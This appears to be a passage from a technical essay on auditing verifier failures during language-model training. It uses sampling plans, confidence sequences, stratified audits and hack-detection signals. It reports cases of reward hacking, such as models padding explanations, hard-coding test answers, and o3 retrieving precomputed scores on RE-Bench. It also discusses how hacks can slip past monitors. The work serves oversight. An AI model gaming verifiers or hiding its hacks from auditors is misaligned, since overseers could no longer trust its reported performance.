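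If each item is defective with the same probability p, the long-run fraction inspected, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, derives from the average length of the two phases, is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With i = 300 and f = 1%, the inspector examines 1.8% of items when 0.2% are defective, 17% when 1% are, and 81% when 2% are. Inspection increases with the defect rate without anyone having to estimate p. Inspectors remove or replace the defects they find, much as a developer might withdraw the reward from a confirmed failure. The rate at which defects slip through, p(1 − F), peaks at 0.87% when about 1.2% of items are defective, then falls because the inspector examines more of them. The upper end is unrealistic for human auditors because reading 81% of 1,000 outputs takes 270 hours per training step, so full inspection would in practice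 mean pausing the run.

The 0.87% limit also assumes *statistical control*, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. A model in training violates both conditions, since each update can change the failure rate and rollouts of the same task tend to fail together. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan guarantees a limit even without control, which Hryniewicz gives as (1 − f)/(1 + if), or 24.75% for i = 300 and f = 1%.

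In the worst case behind that figure, the process delivers 300 good items during full inspection, then only defects once sampling begins. On average, the first defect the inspector catches is the hundredth, so 99 of every 400 items are defects that slip through. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case hardly realistic, because it would take an "evil demon" that knows which phase the inspector is in.

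Training falls between a steady process and the demon. The inspection phases can affect the model even if it doesn't detect them. During sampling, almost all failures keep their reward, which can make them more common, and during full inspection they lose it. This resembles the demon's pattern but is much less abrupt. A developer could therefore use the plan's switching rule but shouldn't quote 0.87% as a guarantee.

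A more plausible danger is a sudden jump from an acceptable failure rate to an unacceptable one. Dodge suggested choosing the audit fraction f to limit the chance of missing such a jump over the next N outputs. If the failure rate jumps to p, that chance is (1 − fp)^N. With p = 2% and f = 1%, it falls to 5% after about 15,000 outputs, which contain about 300 failures, the same number as under gradual growth.

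Some later plans are less suitable for training. Multi-level plans reduce the sampling fraction f as a clean record grows, which saves effort if quality is stable. During training, however, the clean record comes from earlier versions of the model. If f drops from 1% to 0.25%, the number of failures that must occur for a 95% chance of detection rises from 300 to 1,200. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, an ASTM standard, also has a plan for short production runs that permits a smaller i.

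### Stopping when the results look good

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so auditors can't rely on it if they watch results accumulate during a run and stop once the failure rate looks low enough. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a form of "p-hacking". Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With roughly normal data, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one miss from 5% to about 19%, and a hundred raise it to about 37%.

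If the failure rate is constant and every audit since the first has been clean, an auditor can check the 3/n upper bound after each audit without raising the chance of error. The bound can wrongly exclude a rate p only if roughly the first 3/p audits are all clean, and the chance of that is 5% however often the auditor checks. This no longer holds if the auditor restarts the count after each failure. At a steady failure rate of 0.2%, a streak of 1,497 clean audits, about the length needed to exclude that rate, will eventually occur by luck, after about 9,500 audits on average. Restarting makes sense after someone has repaired the verifier, because the old results no longer describe it.

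An auditor who wants to continue after failures have appeared needs a *confidence sequence*. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain their targets simultaneously with at least the stated probability. The auditor can stop at any time and for any reason, or continue past the planned end. In their comparison, the intervals were less than twice as wide as the usual ones. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the usual precision could take up to about four times as many audits.

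The choice of formula matters for rare failures. Applied to audits scored 0 or 1, the simplest one in that paper gives a 95% interval after t audits of

observed failure rate ± 0.85 × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(208)) / t]

After 10,000 audits the margin is still ±2.1 percentage points, about ten times a failure rate of 0.2%. The formula allows for the largest variance that 0-or-1 outcomes can have, but rare failures have far less variance. Howard and colleagues also derive an *empirical-Bernstein* sequence, which suits rare failures better because it adapts to the variance in the data.

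Most training runs have a planned length, so the auditor doesn't need a guarantee that lasts forever. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct narrower intervals that are simultaneously valid at every sample size from m to a chosen multiple of m. If the multiple is 1, the result is an ordinary interval, and as the multiple grows without limit, the guarantee becomes that of a confidence sequence. These intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, which is doubtful when a thousand audits have found only two failures.

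When the rate changes, Howard and colleagues' sequence covers the average rate over everything sampled so far. In the invented run, the average up to step 77 is 0.40%, while the current rate is 2.1%. Auditors can instead estimate the rate from recent steps only, but this leaves them with little data. With 10 audits per step, the last 10 steps provide 100 audits, and even if all are clean, the upper bound on the rate is still about 3%.

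### Runs in which every output has a label

Experiments that label every rollout show how failures develop. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-billion-parameter model that explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The policy covers only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which facts determined each decision. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on rewards from a flawed verifier, while an exact verifier scored every rollout without influencing training.

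One flawed verifier checked whether the facts cited in an explanation were enough to guarantee the decision. It didn't penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. On 96 held-out cases, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed verifier's score was 0.940. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The gap between flawed and true scores widened from the first steps. Within the first third of training, the number of cited facts distinguished the padded runs from the others, but the number of words did not, so monitoring length alone would have missed the change.

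These are graded scores, so they don't give a failure rate or doubling time. The run had 1,200 rollouts (eight per step for 150 steps), so a 1% audit would cover only about 12. About a quarter of all the rollouts would have to be failures for that audit to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

A second flawed verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. It couldn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, yet it did not produce the same padding. Nearly every rollout soon received full reward, so rewards within a group no longer differed and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Similarly, p(1 − p) in the growth formula approaches zero as the verifier accepts almost everything. A high failure rate therefore does not imply a fast-growing one.

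Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software and settings. Training with the flawed verifier gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten runs, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the discrepancy. For this task, the flawed verifier seems to lower the true score consistently, but these results don't give a dependable estimate of how much.

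Deng and colleagues tried to predict when hacking takes over. They recorded 325 training runs, with more than 19.3 million labelled rollouts, and defined *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They studied the hidden test function and also prompts that show a few example tests and ask for minimal code, which a model can satisfy by hard-coding the answers. A model that hacked more before training did not always reach onset sooner. Onset also varied with the order of the tasks, the learning rate and chance differences between repeated runs.

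Sampling more rollouts per task could make hacking start earlier in training, probably because a rare hack has more chances to appear and earn a reward. It also weakens an audit with a fixed daily quota. If each task has 64 rollouts instead of 16 and auditors read the same number as before, the audited fraction f falls to a quarter of its previous value and the 3/f threshold quadruples.

The SimHack simulator assigns each task a probability of a correct, hacked or other output. It draws a group of outputs, scores them against one another as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all tasks, since learning a hack on one task can spread it to others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in eight training set-ups for a four-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on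 average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same set-up. Both methods had zero error on one set-up, probably because its runs never reached onset and the last step was counted instead. Excluding that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

For planning audits, the early end of the distribution matters more than the median, and SimHack had little advantage there. Its error for the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the five real runs. It also needs labelled hacks from earlier runs on the same pool of tasks, so it can forecast the spread of a known loophole but cannot reveal an unknown one. Onset also comes late for auditing. With the usual 256 rollouts per step, at least 128 are hacks at that point, so a constant 1% audit that started only then would still pass the 300-failure mark within about three steps. A forecast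 would be most useful for increasing the audited fraction well before the predicted onset, while hacks are still rare.

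## Dividing an audit budget between suspicious and ordinary outputs

So far, every accepted output from a given training step has had the same chance of being audited. Auditors who know something about where failures occur can do better with *stratified sampling*. They sort the outputs into groups, called strata, decide how many to audit in each, and draw that number at random. In the running example, one stratum is the 5,000 flagged outputs, 2% of which are failures, and the other is the 95,000 ordinary outputs, about 0.105% of which are failures.

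The best split depends on whether they want to find one failure or estimate the overall rate.

### Finding one failure

If auditors examine n_h random outputs from stratum h, whose failure rate is p_h, all of them are correct with probability (1 − p_h)^n_h. The draws in different strata are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − product over all strata of (1 − p_h)^n_h

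The logarithm of that product is the sum of n_h × ln(1 − p_h), so each audit in a stratum lowers it by the same amount. Auditing a flagged output lowers it by 0.0202 and auditing an ordinary one by 0.00105, so one flagged audit lowers it as much as about 19 ordinary ones. The quickest way to find a failure is therefore to audit every output in the stratum with the highest failure rate before starting on the next stratum.

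In the running example, a 95% chance of finding a failure takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.98), or 149 audits of flagged outputs, compared with 1,497 audits under random sampling. At 20 minutes per audit, targeting saves about 450 hours. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* (2011) uses the same standard for surveys that search farms for undiscovered infections, where the best design has the highest chance of detection for a given budget or the lowest cost for a given chance.

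Ranking strata by failure rate alone can mislead if reading time or auditor sensitivity differs between them. If flagged outputs take longer to read, auditors should compare the failures they expect to find per hour, though here flagged outputs would remain the better choice unless each took 19 times as long. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, an assessment of surveillance for the sheep disease scrapie, notes that testing improves if inspectors select animals that are more likely to carry the infection, or in which a test is more likely to detect it. For a verifier audit, this means comparing the failure rate multiplied by the auditor's sensitivity in each stratum. A signal that flags long, tangled programs might select outputs with more failures but also make each failure harder for auditors to detect.

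### Estimating the overall rate

To estimate the overall failure rate, auditors multiply each stratum's observed rate by W_h, the stratum's share of all outputs, and add the results. Apart from a small correction for sampling without replacement, the variance of this estimate is

variance = sum over all strata of W_h² × S_h² / n_h

where S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h) is the variance of a single output's result.

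The allocation that minimises this variance carries the name of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. One more audit in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h² × S_h² / n_h². As long as that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving an audit to the first lowers the total. No move helps once the reductions are equal, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier for human audits of language-model answers. With N_h outputs in stratum h and n audits in total, it becomes

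n_h = n × N_h S_h / (sum over all strata of N_k S_k)

In the running example, S_h is 0.14 for flagged outputs and 0.0324 for ordinary ones. The products N_h S_h are 700 and 3,081, so Neyman's rule assigns about 93 of 500 audits to flagged outputs and 407 to ordinary ones. Flagged outputs fail 19 times as often, but each is only about 4.3 times as likely to be audited, because S_h is close to the square root of p_h when failures are rare. Ordinary outputs still get most of the audits because there are 19 times as many of them.

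| 500 audits (flagged / ordinary) | Chance of finding a failure | Expected failures found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random (about 25 / 475) | 63% | 1.0 | 0.20 points |
| Neyman (93 / 407) | 90% | 2.3 | 0.17 points |
| Even split (250 / 250) | 99.5% | 5.3 | 0.20 points |
| Mostly flagged (400 / 100) | 99.97% | 8.1 | 0.31 points |
| Only flagged (500 / 0) | over 99.99% | 10 | no estimate |

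Neyman's split estimates the overall failure rate as precisely as about 700 random audits would, and the 400/100 split only as precisely as 208. The even split is a good compromise for a developer who wants both to estimate the rate and to find a failure. It almost always finds at least one, and it estimates the rate as precisely as simple random sampling because the two strata happen to contain equal numbers of failures. None of these estimates is precise, however. Even with Neyman's split, the standard error is nearly as large as the 0.2% rate itself, and reducing it to 0.05 percentage points would take more than 5,000 audits.

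Neyman's rule also requires the failure rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Choi and colleagues first estimate them from a pilot of ten audits per stratum. They add half an observation to both the failure and pass counts, so that a pilot with no failures doesn't imply zero variance, and then allocate the remaining audits using the estimated variances. Ten audits are too few to detect rare failures reliably. In the running example, neither pilot would find a failure 81% of the time. Both strata would then have the same estimated variance, and the method would divide the remaining audits roughly in proportion to stratum size. That allocation has a standard error of 0.199 points, practically the same as that of simple random sampling.

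Proportional allocation did much better in Choi and colleagues' own experiment, where errors were common. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the researchers sorted its answers into strata by its stated confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers for each allocation. The root-mean-square error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers per stratum, because strata with few answers received far too many of the checks. The error was 2.46 points with proportional numbers and only slightly lower, at 2.41, with Neyman's rule and the true rates.

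The gain from unequal sampling depends on how much the strata differ. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a developer needs alongside a model judge. It finds that stratification saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

A wrong guess about the strata does little harm to an estimate. Suppose auditors choose the 93/407 split because they expect a lift of 10, but the true lift is 2. The estimate is still right on average, and its standard error is 0.21 points, compared with 0.20 for simple random sampling.

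### What a clean targeted audit proves

Misjudging the lift does far more damage when auditors read only flagged outputs and find no failures. The lift is the failure rate among flagged outputs divided by the rate among all outputs. If auditors find no failures in 149 randomly chosen flagged outputs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of flagged outputs are failures. To bound the rate among all outputs, they must divide by the lift, so a lift of 10 would put the overall rate below 0.2%. They have to estimate the lift from other data, because an audit that finds no failures can't show where failures are concentrated.

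| True lift | Flagged failure rate if the overall rate is 0.2% | Chance that 149 flagged audits find a failure | Upper bound on the overall rate after 149 clean audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1% | 78% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 45% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 26% | 2.0% |

If the true lift is 2, an audit designed to find a failure 95% of the time will find none more than half the time, and a clean result will support only a bound five times as high as the original. Auditors would need to check 748 flagged outputs to justify the original bound. If the signal misses a new kind of failure completely, even a clean audit of all 5,000 flagged outputs would not bound that failure's rate.

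Veterinary authorities make claims of this kind when a country wants to show it is free of a disease. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, another scrapie assessment, notes that absolute proof is impossible. Authorities therefore choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection the survey should detect, and calculate the chance that the survey would have detected infection at that level. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024), the current reference method is the *scenario tree*, which divides the population into branches with different probabilities of infection.

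The assumed differences enter this calculation openly, as relative risks. If RR_h is the risk in stratum h compared with a baseline stratum, and p is the design prevalence, the assumed rate in the stratum is

p_h = p × RR_h / (sum over all strata of W_k × RR_k)

In the running example, flagged outputs have a relative risk of 19 compared with ordinary outputs. The average relative risk is 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.9, so the flagged rate is 0.2% × 19 / 1.9, or 2%. A lift of 2 corresponds to a relative risk of only about 2.1. Readers who doubt the relative risk of 19 can substitute another value and check how much of the claim still holds.

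In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) applied the method to Switzerland's 52,176 cattle farms with a design prevalence of 0.2%. For one viral disease, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, they identified five risk factors and asked 15 experts how much each one multiplies the risk, in two rounds. The most likely values were 4 for contact with other herds, frequent purchases, closeness to the border and imported cattle, and 2 for having many farms nearby. Of the 83 farms they chose to target, 80 had the same four factors. If the risks multiply, such a farm is 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 times as likely to have the disease as a farm with none.

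The researchers allowed for uncertainty in each relative risk and planned for an unfavourable case, but they didn't consider whether the risk factors depend on one another. They had little data to check the result against. All three farms in a 2009 outbreak had at least one risk factor, but so did about 60% of all Swiss farms, so three farms picked at random would all have at least one 22% of the time. One of the three had four risk factors, which is stronger evidence because few farms have that many.

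Stärk, Regula and colleagues (2006) point out in *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* that targeted surveillance depends on knowledge of risk differences that it cannot generate itself, so that knowledge has to come from other studies. For a verifier, it could come from random audits or from earlier runs with labelled failures, but a lift measured on an earlier model may not hold for a later one.

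Measuring the lift with random audits takes many audits. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to estimate what share of rare cases a system catches is inversely proportional to how common those cases are. In the running example, the signal catches half of the failures. Estimating that share with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes about 12,500 random audits, because only 25 of them would be failures. The estimated lift would still be uncertain by about 2 in either direction.

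### Reserving audits for every stratum

Blickenstorfer and colleagues combined the 83 farms targeted using the experts' relative risks with a random sample of 1,158, giving each part a 90% chance of detecting the disease at the design prevalence. The chance that both parts miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, so together they detect it 99% of the time. If the relative risks are completely wrong, the random part still has a 90% chance of detecting the disease. A purely random survey would need 2,259 farms to reach 99% and would cost €964,800, while the combined survey needs 1,241 farms and would cost €580,600.

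The saving was much smaller for a second disease, enzootic bovine leucosis, whose risk factors were weaker. The combined survey needed 1,750 farms instead of 2,243 but cost only 8% less, partly because high-risk farms had larger herds and therefore more animals to test.

The same design for the running example would combine 1,151 random audits with 114 flagged ones. If the lift is 10, auditors could get the same 99% chance of finding a failure from 228 flagged audits alone. The table shows what auditors gain from the additional thousand or so audits.

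| Where the failures are | 228 flagged audits | 1,151 random and 114 flagged audits |
|---|---|---|
| Lift of 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Lift of 2 | 60% | 94% |
| None among flagged outputs | 0% | 90% |

Few developers would set aside that large a reserve in every audit. A smaller reserve takes few resources but protects against less. If auditors move 30 of the 149 flagged audits to ordinary outputs, their chance of finding a failure falls from 95% to 91%. Increasing the total to 184 audits, with 37 of them on ordinary outputs, restores the 95% chance but adds about 12 hours of work. With a budget of 500 audits, moving 100 to ordinary outputs reduces the expected number of failures found from 10 to 8.1.

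Those 100 audits are too few to measure an ordinary failure rate of 0.105%, but they can reveal a much more common failure that the signal misses. Suppose the model has learned a new hack that never triggers the signal and appears in 3% of ordinary outputs, or 2,850 in all. Auditing flagged outputs could not find this hack, but 100 random audits of ordinary outputs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

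The reserve also gives every output a nonzero chance of being audited, which is necessary for estimating the overall rate. To do this, each stratum needs its own minimum number of audits, and selection within it must be random, as in the surveillance designs that Stärk and colleagues describe. If auditors read only the most suspicious-looking flagged outputs, they don't have a random sample even of the flagged ones. Choi and colleagues require at least one audit per stratum, but estimating the variance within a stratum requires at least two.

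### Tax audits as a test of the trade-off

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits suspicious tax returns to recover money and uses separate research audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. GAO's 2024 review, *Tax Gap*, reports that for tax year 2021 the IRS chose 1,500 returns for research audits at random from groups that cover all individual taxpayers, and selected another 2,500 with a high expected tax change. For the previous tax year, the IRS had cut the programme to 1,500 audits because of a pandemic backlog, keeping only the sample covering all individual taxpayers.

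The random part has also shrunk over the years, and IRS officials expect this to make the estimate of unpaid tax less certain. The redesigned sample includes fewer than 500 returns that claim a tax credit for low earners, down from more than 2,500. GAO also says it could take years to find out whether the new models rank risks correctly.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off using research audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated each year's roughly 14,000 audited tax returns as the whole population and had each method select 600 returns per year from a random 80% of them. Every method chose at random for the first two years, because audit results arrive late. After that, a model trained on the results predicted how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would reveal. The researchers repeated the experiment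 with 20 different subsamples.

| Selection method | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated unpaid tax | Standard deviation of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4 points |
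| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 points |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection. But when the researchers used the same model to estimate unpaid tax across the whole population, the estimate was off by 16.4% on average. Choosing 10% of audits at random reduced that error to 6.1%, and the 5% drop in recovered tax was within the range of chance. Recovered tax fell to $38.7 million with 20% random audits and $33.1 million with 40%, the latter about a quarter less than with no random audits.

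An estimate from the random audits alone is unbiased in theory, but with only about 60 of them a year it varied widely. Henderson and colleagues designed *adaptive bin sampling* to address this. In the version shown in the table, 80% of the audits go to the returns with the highest predictions. The method sorts the remaining returns into strata by predicted yield. It then repeatedly picks a stratum, favoring those with high yields, and draws a return from it at random. Every stratum has a guaranteed minimum chance of being picked. Because each return's probability of selection is known, a weighted estimate can correct for the uneven selection.

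The fairest comparison for adaptive bin sampling is the method that used 20% ordinary random audits, since both select about 120 returns a year by chance. Adaptive bin sampling recovered $1.8 million more, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 24.5 points instead of 29.9. Varying the chance of selection by predicted yield thus improved both the amount recovered and the precision of the estimates, as long as no stratum's chance fell to zero.

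These results are encouraging for targeted audits, but tax errors are far more common than the verifier failures in the running example. Nearly half of the randomly selected returns had an error of at least $200, so 60 random audits would find about 28 such returns. At a failure rate of 0.2%, 60 random audits of a verifier's accepted outputs have an 11% chance of finding at least one failure, and if all 60 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 5%.

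## Signals that direct auditors to likely failures

A targeted audit saves work only if some signal separates suspicious outputs from ordinary ones before anyone reads them. The running example assumed a signal with a lift of 10. Auditors can calculate a real detector's lift from two rates that researchers often report: the share of failures the detector flags and the share of correct outputs it flags.

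### From a detector's hit rate to its lift

Suppose a detector flags a share t of all failures and a share F of all outputs. If the overall failure rate is p, flagged failures make up pt of all outputs, so the failure rate among flagged outputs is pt/F. Dividing by p gives

lift = t / F

When failures are rare, nearly all the outputs that the detector flags are in fact correct, so F is close to the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that it flags.

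In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to recognise hacks in the records of command-line agents. It caught 83% of the hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a lift of roughly 16. In the running example, such a detector would flag 166 of the 200 failures and 4,990 correct outputs, so 3.2% of flagged outputs would be failures.

The same detector has a much lower lift where failures are common. About a third of the records in the study were hacks, and at that rate the detector flags 31% of all records and has a lift of 2.7. Even a perfect detector could not exceed 3, because the failure rate among flagged records cannot exceed 100%. Auditors should therefore use the two rates from a published test to recalculate the lift for their own failure rate.

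The network relies heavily on what agents write about their work. Belenky and colleagues removed that text, leaving the commands and their results. They then tested both the original network and a new one trained without the text. The table applies their hit rates to the running example.

| Detector at a 5% false-alarm rate | Hacks caught | Lift at a failure rate of 0.2% | Flagged audits for a 95% chance of a hit |
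|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's reasoning | 83% | 16 | about 90 |
| Trained without the reasoning | 23% | 4.5 | about 330 |
| Trained with it, tested without it | 8.5% | 1.7 | about 880 |

The hacks that the second detector missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands for listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents use too.

Even 83% may be too high for a training run. The agents in the data had instructions to hack, and a language model later rewrote their messages to hide this. Belenky and colleagues discarded about a third of the rewritten records because the messages still mentioned the instructions. A model that discovers a hack during training has no such instructions and may write nothing about what it is doing.

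### High reward

The reward is a signal auditors already have. Errors that raise an output's score also move it up the ranking, so they are overrepresented among the highest-scoring outputs.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Let each output's score be the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Among outputs with a given score,

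average error = score × error variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, error makes up half of a high score on average. The top 1% of outputs have an average score of about 3.8, made up of 1.9 of quality and 1.9 of error, although the average error over all outputs is zero. If a failure is an output whose score exceeds its quality by more than 2, failures make up 2.3% of all outputs but 44% of the top 1%, a lift of 19.

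The highest-scoring 1% of outputs contains only about 19% of the failures. In the other failures, the error raised a poor output to a middling score. A high score is also a weaker signal of failure when scores are more accurate. If the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, only a fifth of a high score is error on average, and auditors who read the top outputs will mostly find good work.

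METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes how its staff looked for unusually high scores among runs by OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and inspected those runs by hand. They found hacks in three families of tasks. For example, one program was supposed to do a fast calculation but instead retrieved the answer that the scoring system had already computed. The staff then read every o3 run in those three families and found far more hacks than they had by checking high scores, since many attempts at hacking had failed.

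An audit of accepted outputs that read only high scores would miss less than that comparison suggests, because a failed hack is not a verifier failure. But METR's staff read every run only in families where a high score had already exposed a hack, so they would have missed all the hacks in any family where every hack earned an ordinary score.

High scores could not be used to flag suspicious runs on METR's other task collection, HCAST, where many tasks are pass/fail and no score can exceed 1. METR instead used another language model to flag suspicious runs, which people then reviewed. The reviewers found hacks in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs, while the rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high. METR also compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model. High scores revealed three hacks and the model monitor revealed four, for a combined total of five distinct hacks. METR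 concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often has the HCAST problem. If every accepted output receives a reward of 1, the reward cannot rank them. Auditors can instead look for success where they expected failure. Suppose the model solves a task correctly with probability g and produces a wrong output that passes with probability h. The failure rate among accepted outputs for that task is

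h / (g + h)

If the verifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of all rollouts, these errors make up 0.11% of accepted rollouts on an easy task that the model solves 90% of the time, but 9% on a hard task that it solves 1% of the time. For the same reason, an accepted rollout is suspicious if the verifier rejected most of the others in its group.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides some evidence that exploitable tasks have surprisingly high pass rates. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software issues by writing *patches*, or changes to the code. A language model wrote deliberately incorrect patches for each task, and at least one passed the project's own tests in 14 tasks. The model succeeded on nine of these with its first attempts and on the other five only after seeing why its earlier patches had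 failed, so a more persistent attacker might have exploited more tasks.

Rajan then compared pass rates for 134 published submissions to the benchmark. On average, they passed the 14 hackable tasks 25.64 percentage points more often than the other 35. The gap was partly because the hackable tasks were easier. Among tasks that human developers had given the same difficulty rating, the gap was 14.14 points, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the hackable tasks.

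The 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points is too narrow because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. The hackable tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so something else about those projects could explain part of the gap. Rajan also did not check whether the submissions' accepted patches on hackable tasks were wrong.

A gap of this size makes a single success weak evidence that a task is hackable. If models passed 60% of robust tasks and 74% of hackable ones, one pass would raise the probability from 29% to 33%, a lift of less than 1.2. Auditors would learn more from successes on tasks that models should almost never solve.

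Auditors also need an estimate of difficulty that doesn't come from the verifier. Rajan considered using the average pass rate across models but rejected it because hacks raise that rate, which would make the exploitable tasks look easy. Human ratings avoid this problem, but estimates from an earlier version of the model in training don't if that version already used the hack. Even with good difficulty ratings, looking for surprising passes misses failures on easy tasks, where a pass is expected.

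### Uncertainty

When the verifier is a model judge, auditors can read the outputs it accepted with the lowest confidence. Some judges report a probability with each verdict. For others, auditors can request several verdicts on the same output and look for verdicts that disagree.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict only when its measured uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it refers the case to a person. The method uses human-labelled cases to set the threshold so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts very probably stays below a chosen limit. If that limit is 1%, 100,000 verdicts may still contain up to 1,000 errors, and no person reviews any of those verdicts.

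Split votes have the same weakness, since they often miss failures that the judge accepts consistently. If a judge accepts a failure half the time, five independent votes all accept it only 3% of the time, so a split will probably expose it. But if the judge accepts the failure 98% of the time, all five votes accept it 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning may make such cases more common, because an output that the judge accepts 98% of the time earns almost twice as much reward on average as one that it accepts half the time.

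Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how much better than chance these signals are. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 6,105 questions about company filings and got 30% of them wrong. The study compared ways of choosing 20% of the answers for human review:

| How reviewers choose 20% of the answers | Errors caught | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 1 |
| Lowest self-assessed probability of being right | 37% | 1.85 |
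| A trained combination of output-based signals | 38% | 1.9 |
| A probe of the model's internal activations | 45% | 2.25 |

A *probe* is a simple classifier, here trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Errors were so common that even a perfect ranking would have had a lift of only 3.3.

About 62% of the errors were answers that the model repeated in all eight further attempts at the question. Among answers repeated this consistently, the best output-based signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% to 63% of the time, depending on which of three models had answered, compared with 50% by chance. The probe did so 68% to 77% of the time, so the activations contain some information about confident errors that the stated confidence doesn't. The models were assessing their own answers, and the pool included every answer.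 Such signals are less informative in an audit of accepted outputs, because the judge has already rejected the outputs it considered most doubtful.

Those percentages are values of a standard measure called AUROC, the chance that a ranking puts a random error ahead of a random correct answer. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show why AUROC can mislead auditors with little time. If reviewers read the most suspicious fraction m of answers, they catch some share of the errors. Averaged over every m from 0 to 1, that share equals

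error rate / 2 + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

AUROC gives as much weight to a plan that reviews 80% of outputs as to one that reviews 5%, but auditors who can read 500 of 100,000 outputs care only about the top 0.5% of the ranking.

In one of Gulati and Wunder's tests, on school mathematics problems, a judge's stated probability and a probe of its activations had AUROCs too close to tell apart. Yet when reviewers could read only 5% of the answers, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors, which adds almost 1.9 to the lift over random sampling. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the probe found between 1.3 and 22.5 points more. But in tests with somewhat different settings, its AUROC fell whenever the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. To use such a probe, a developer would need labelled outputs from tasks like those in the run, and would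 have to check the probe again as the model changed.

Choosing uncertain cases for human review can also be only slightly better than choosing cases at random. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a few human checks to correct a model judge's choices between pairs of answers. On coding questions, the judge agreed with people 63.55% of the time. The full system raised this by 3.33 percentage points when it chose uncertain and informative cases for review, and by 2.80 points when it chose cases at random. With its main network untrained, the system gained 1.17 points from targeted selection and 2.59 from random selection, so targeting based on a poor model's uncertainty estimates can do worse than random selection.

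### Disagreement between verifiers

A second verifier can check everything that the first one accepts, so that people read only the outputs the second one rejects. How well this works depends on how often the second verifier accepts a failure that the first one accepted, and how often it rejects a correct output. The table applies three combinations of these rates to the running example.

| Failures the second verifier also accepts | Correct outputs it rejects | Outputs for people to read | Failures among them | Lift |
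|---|---|---|---|---|
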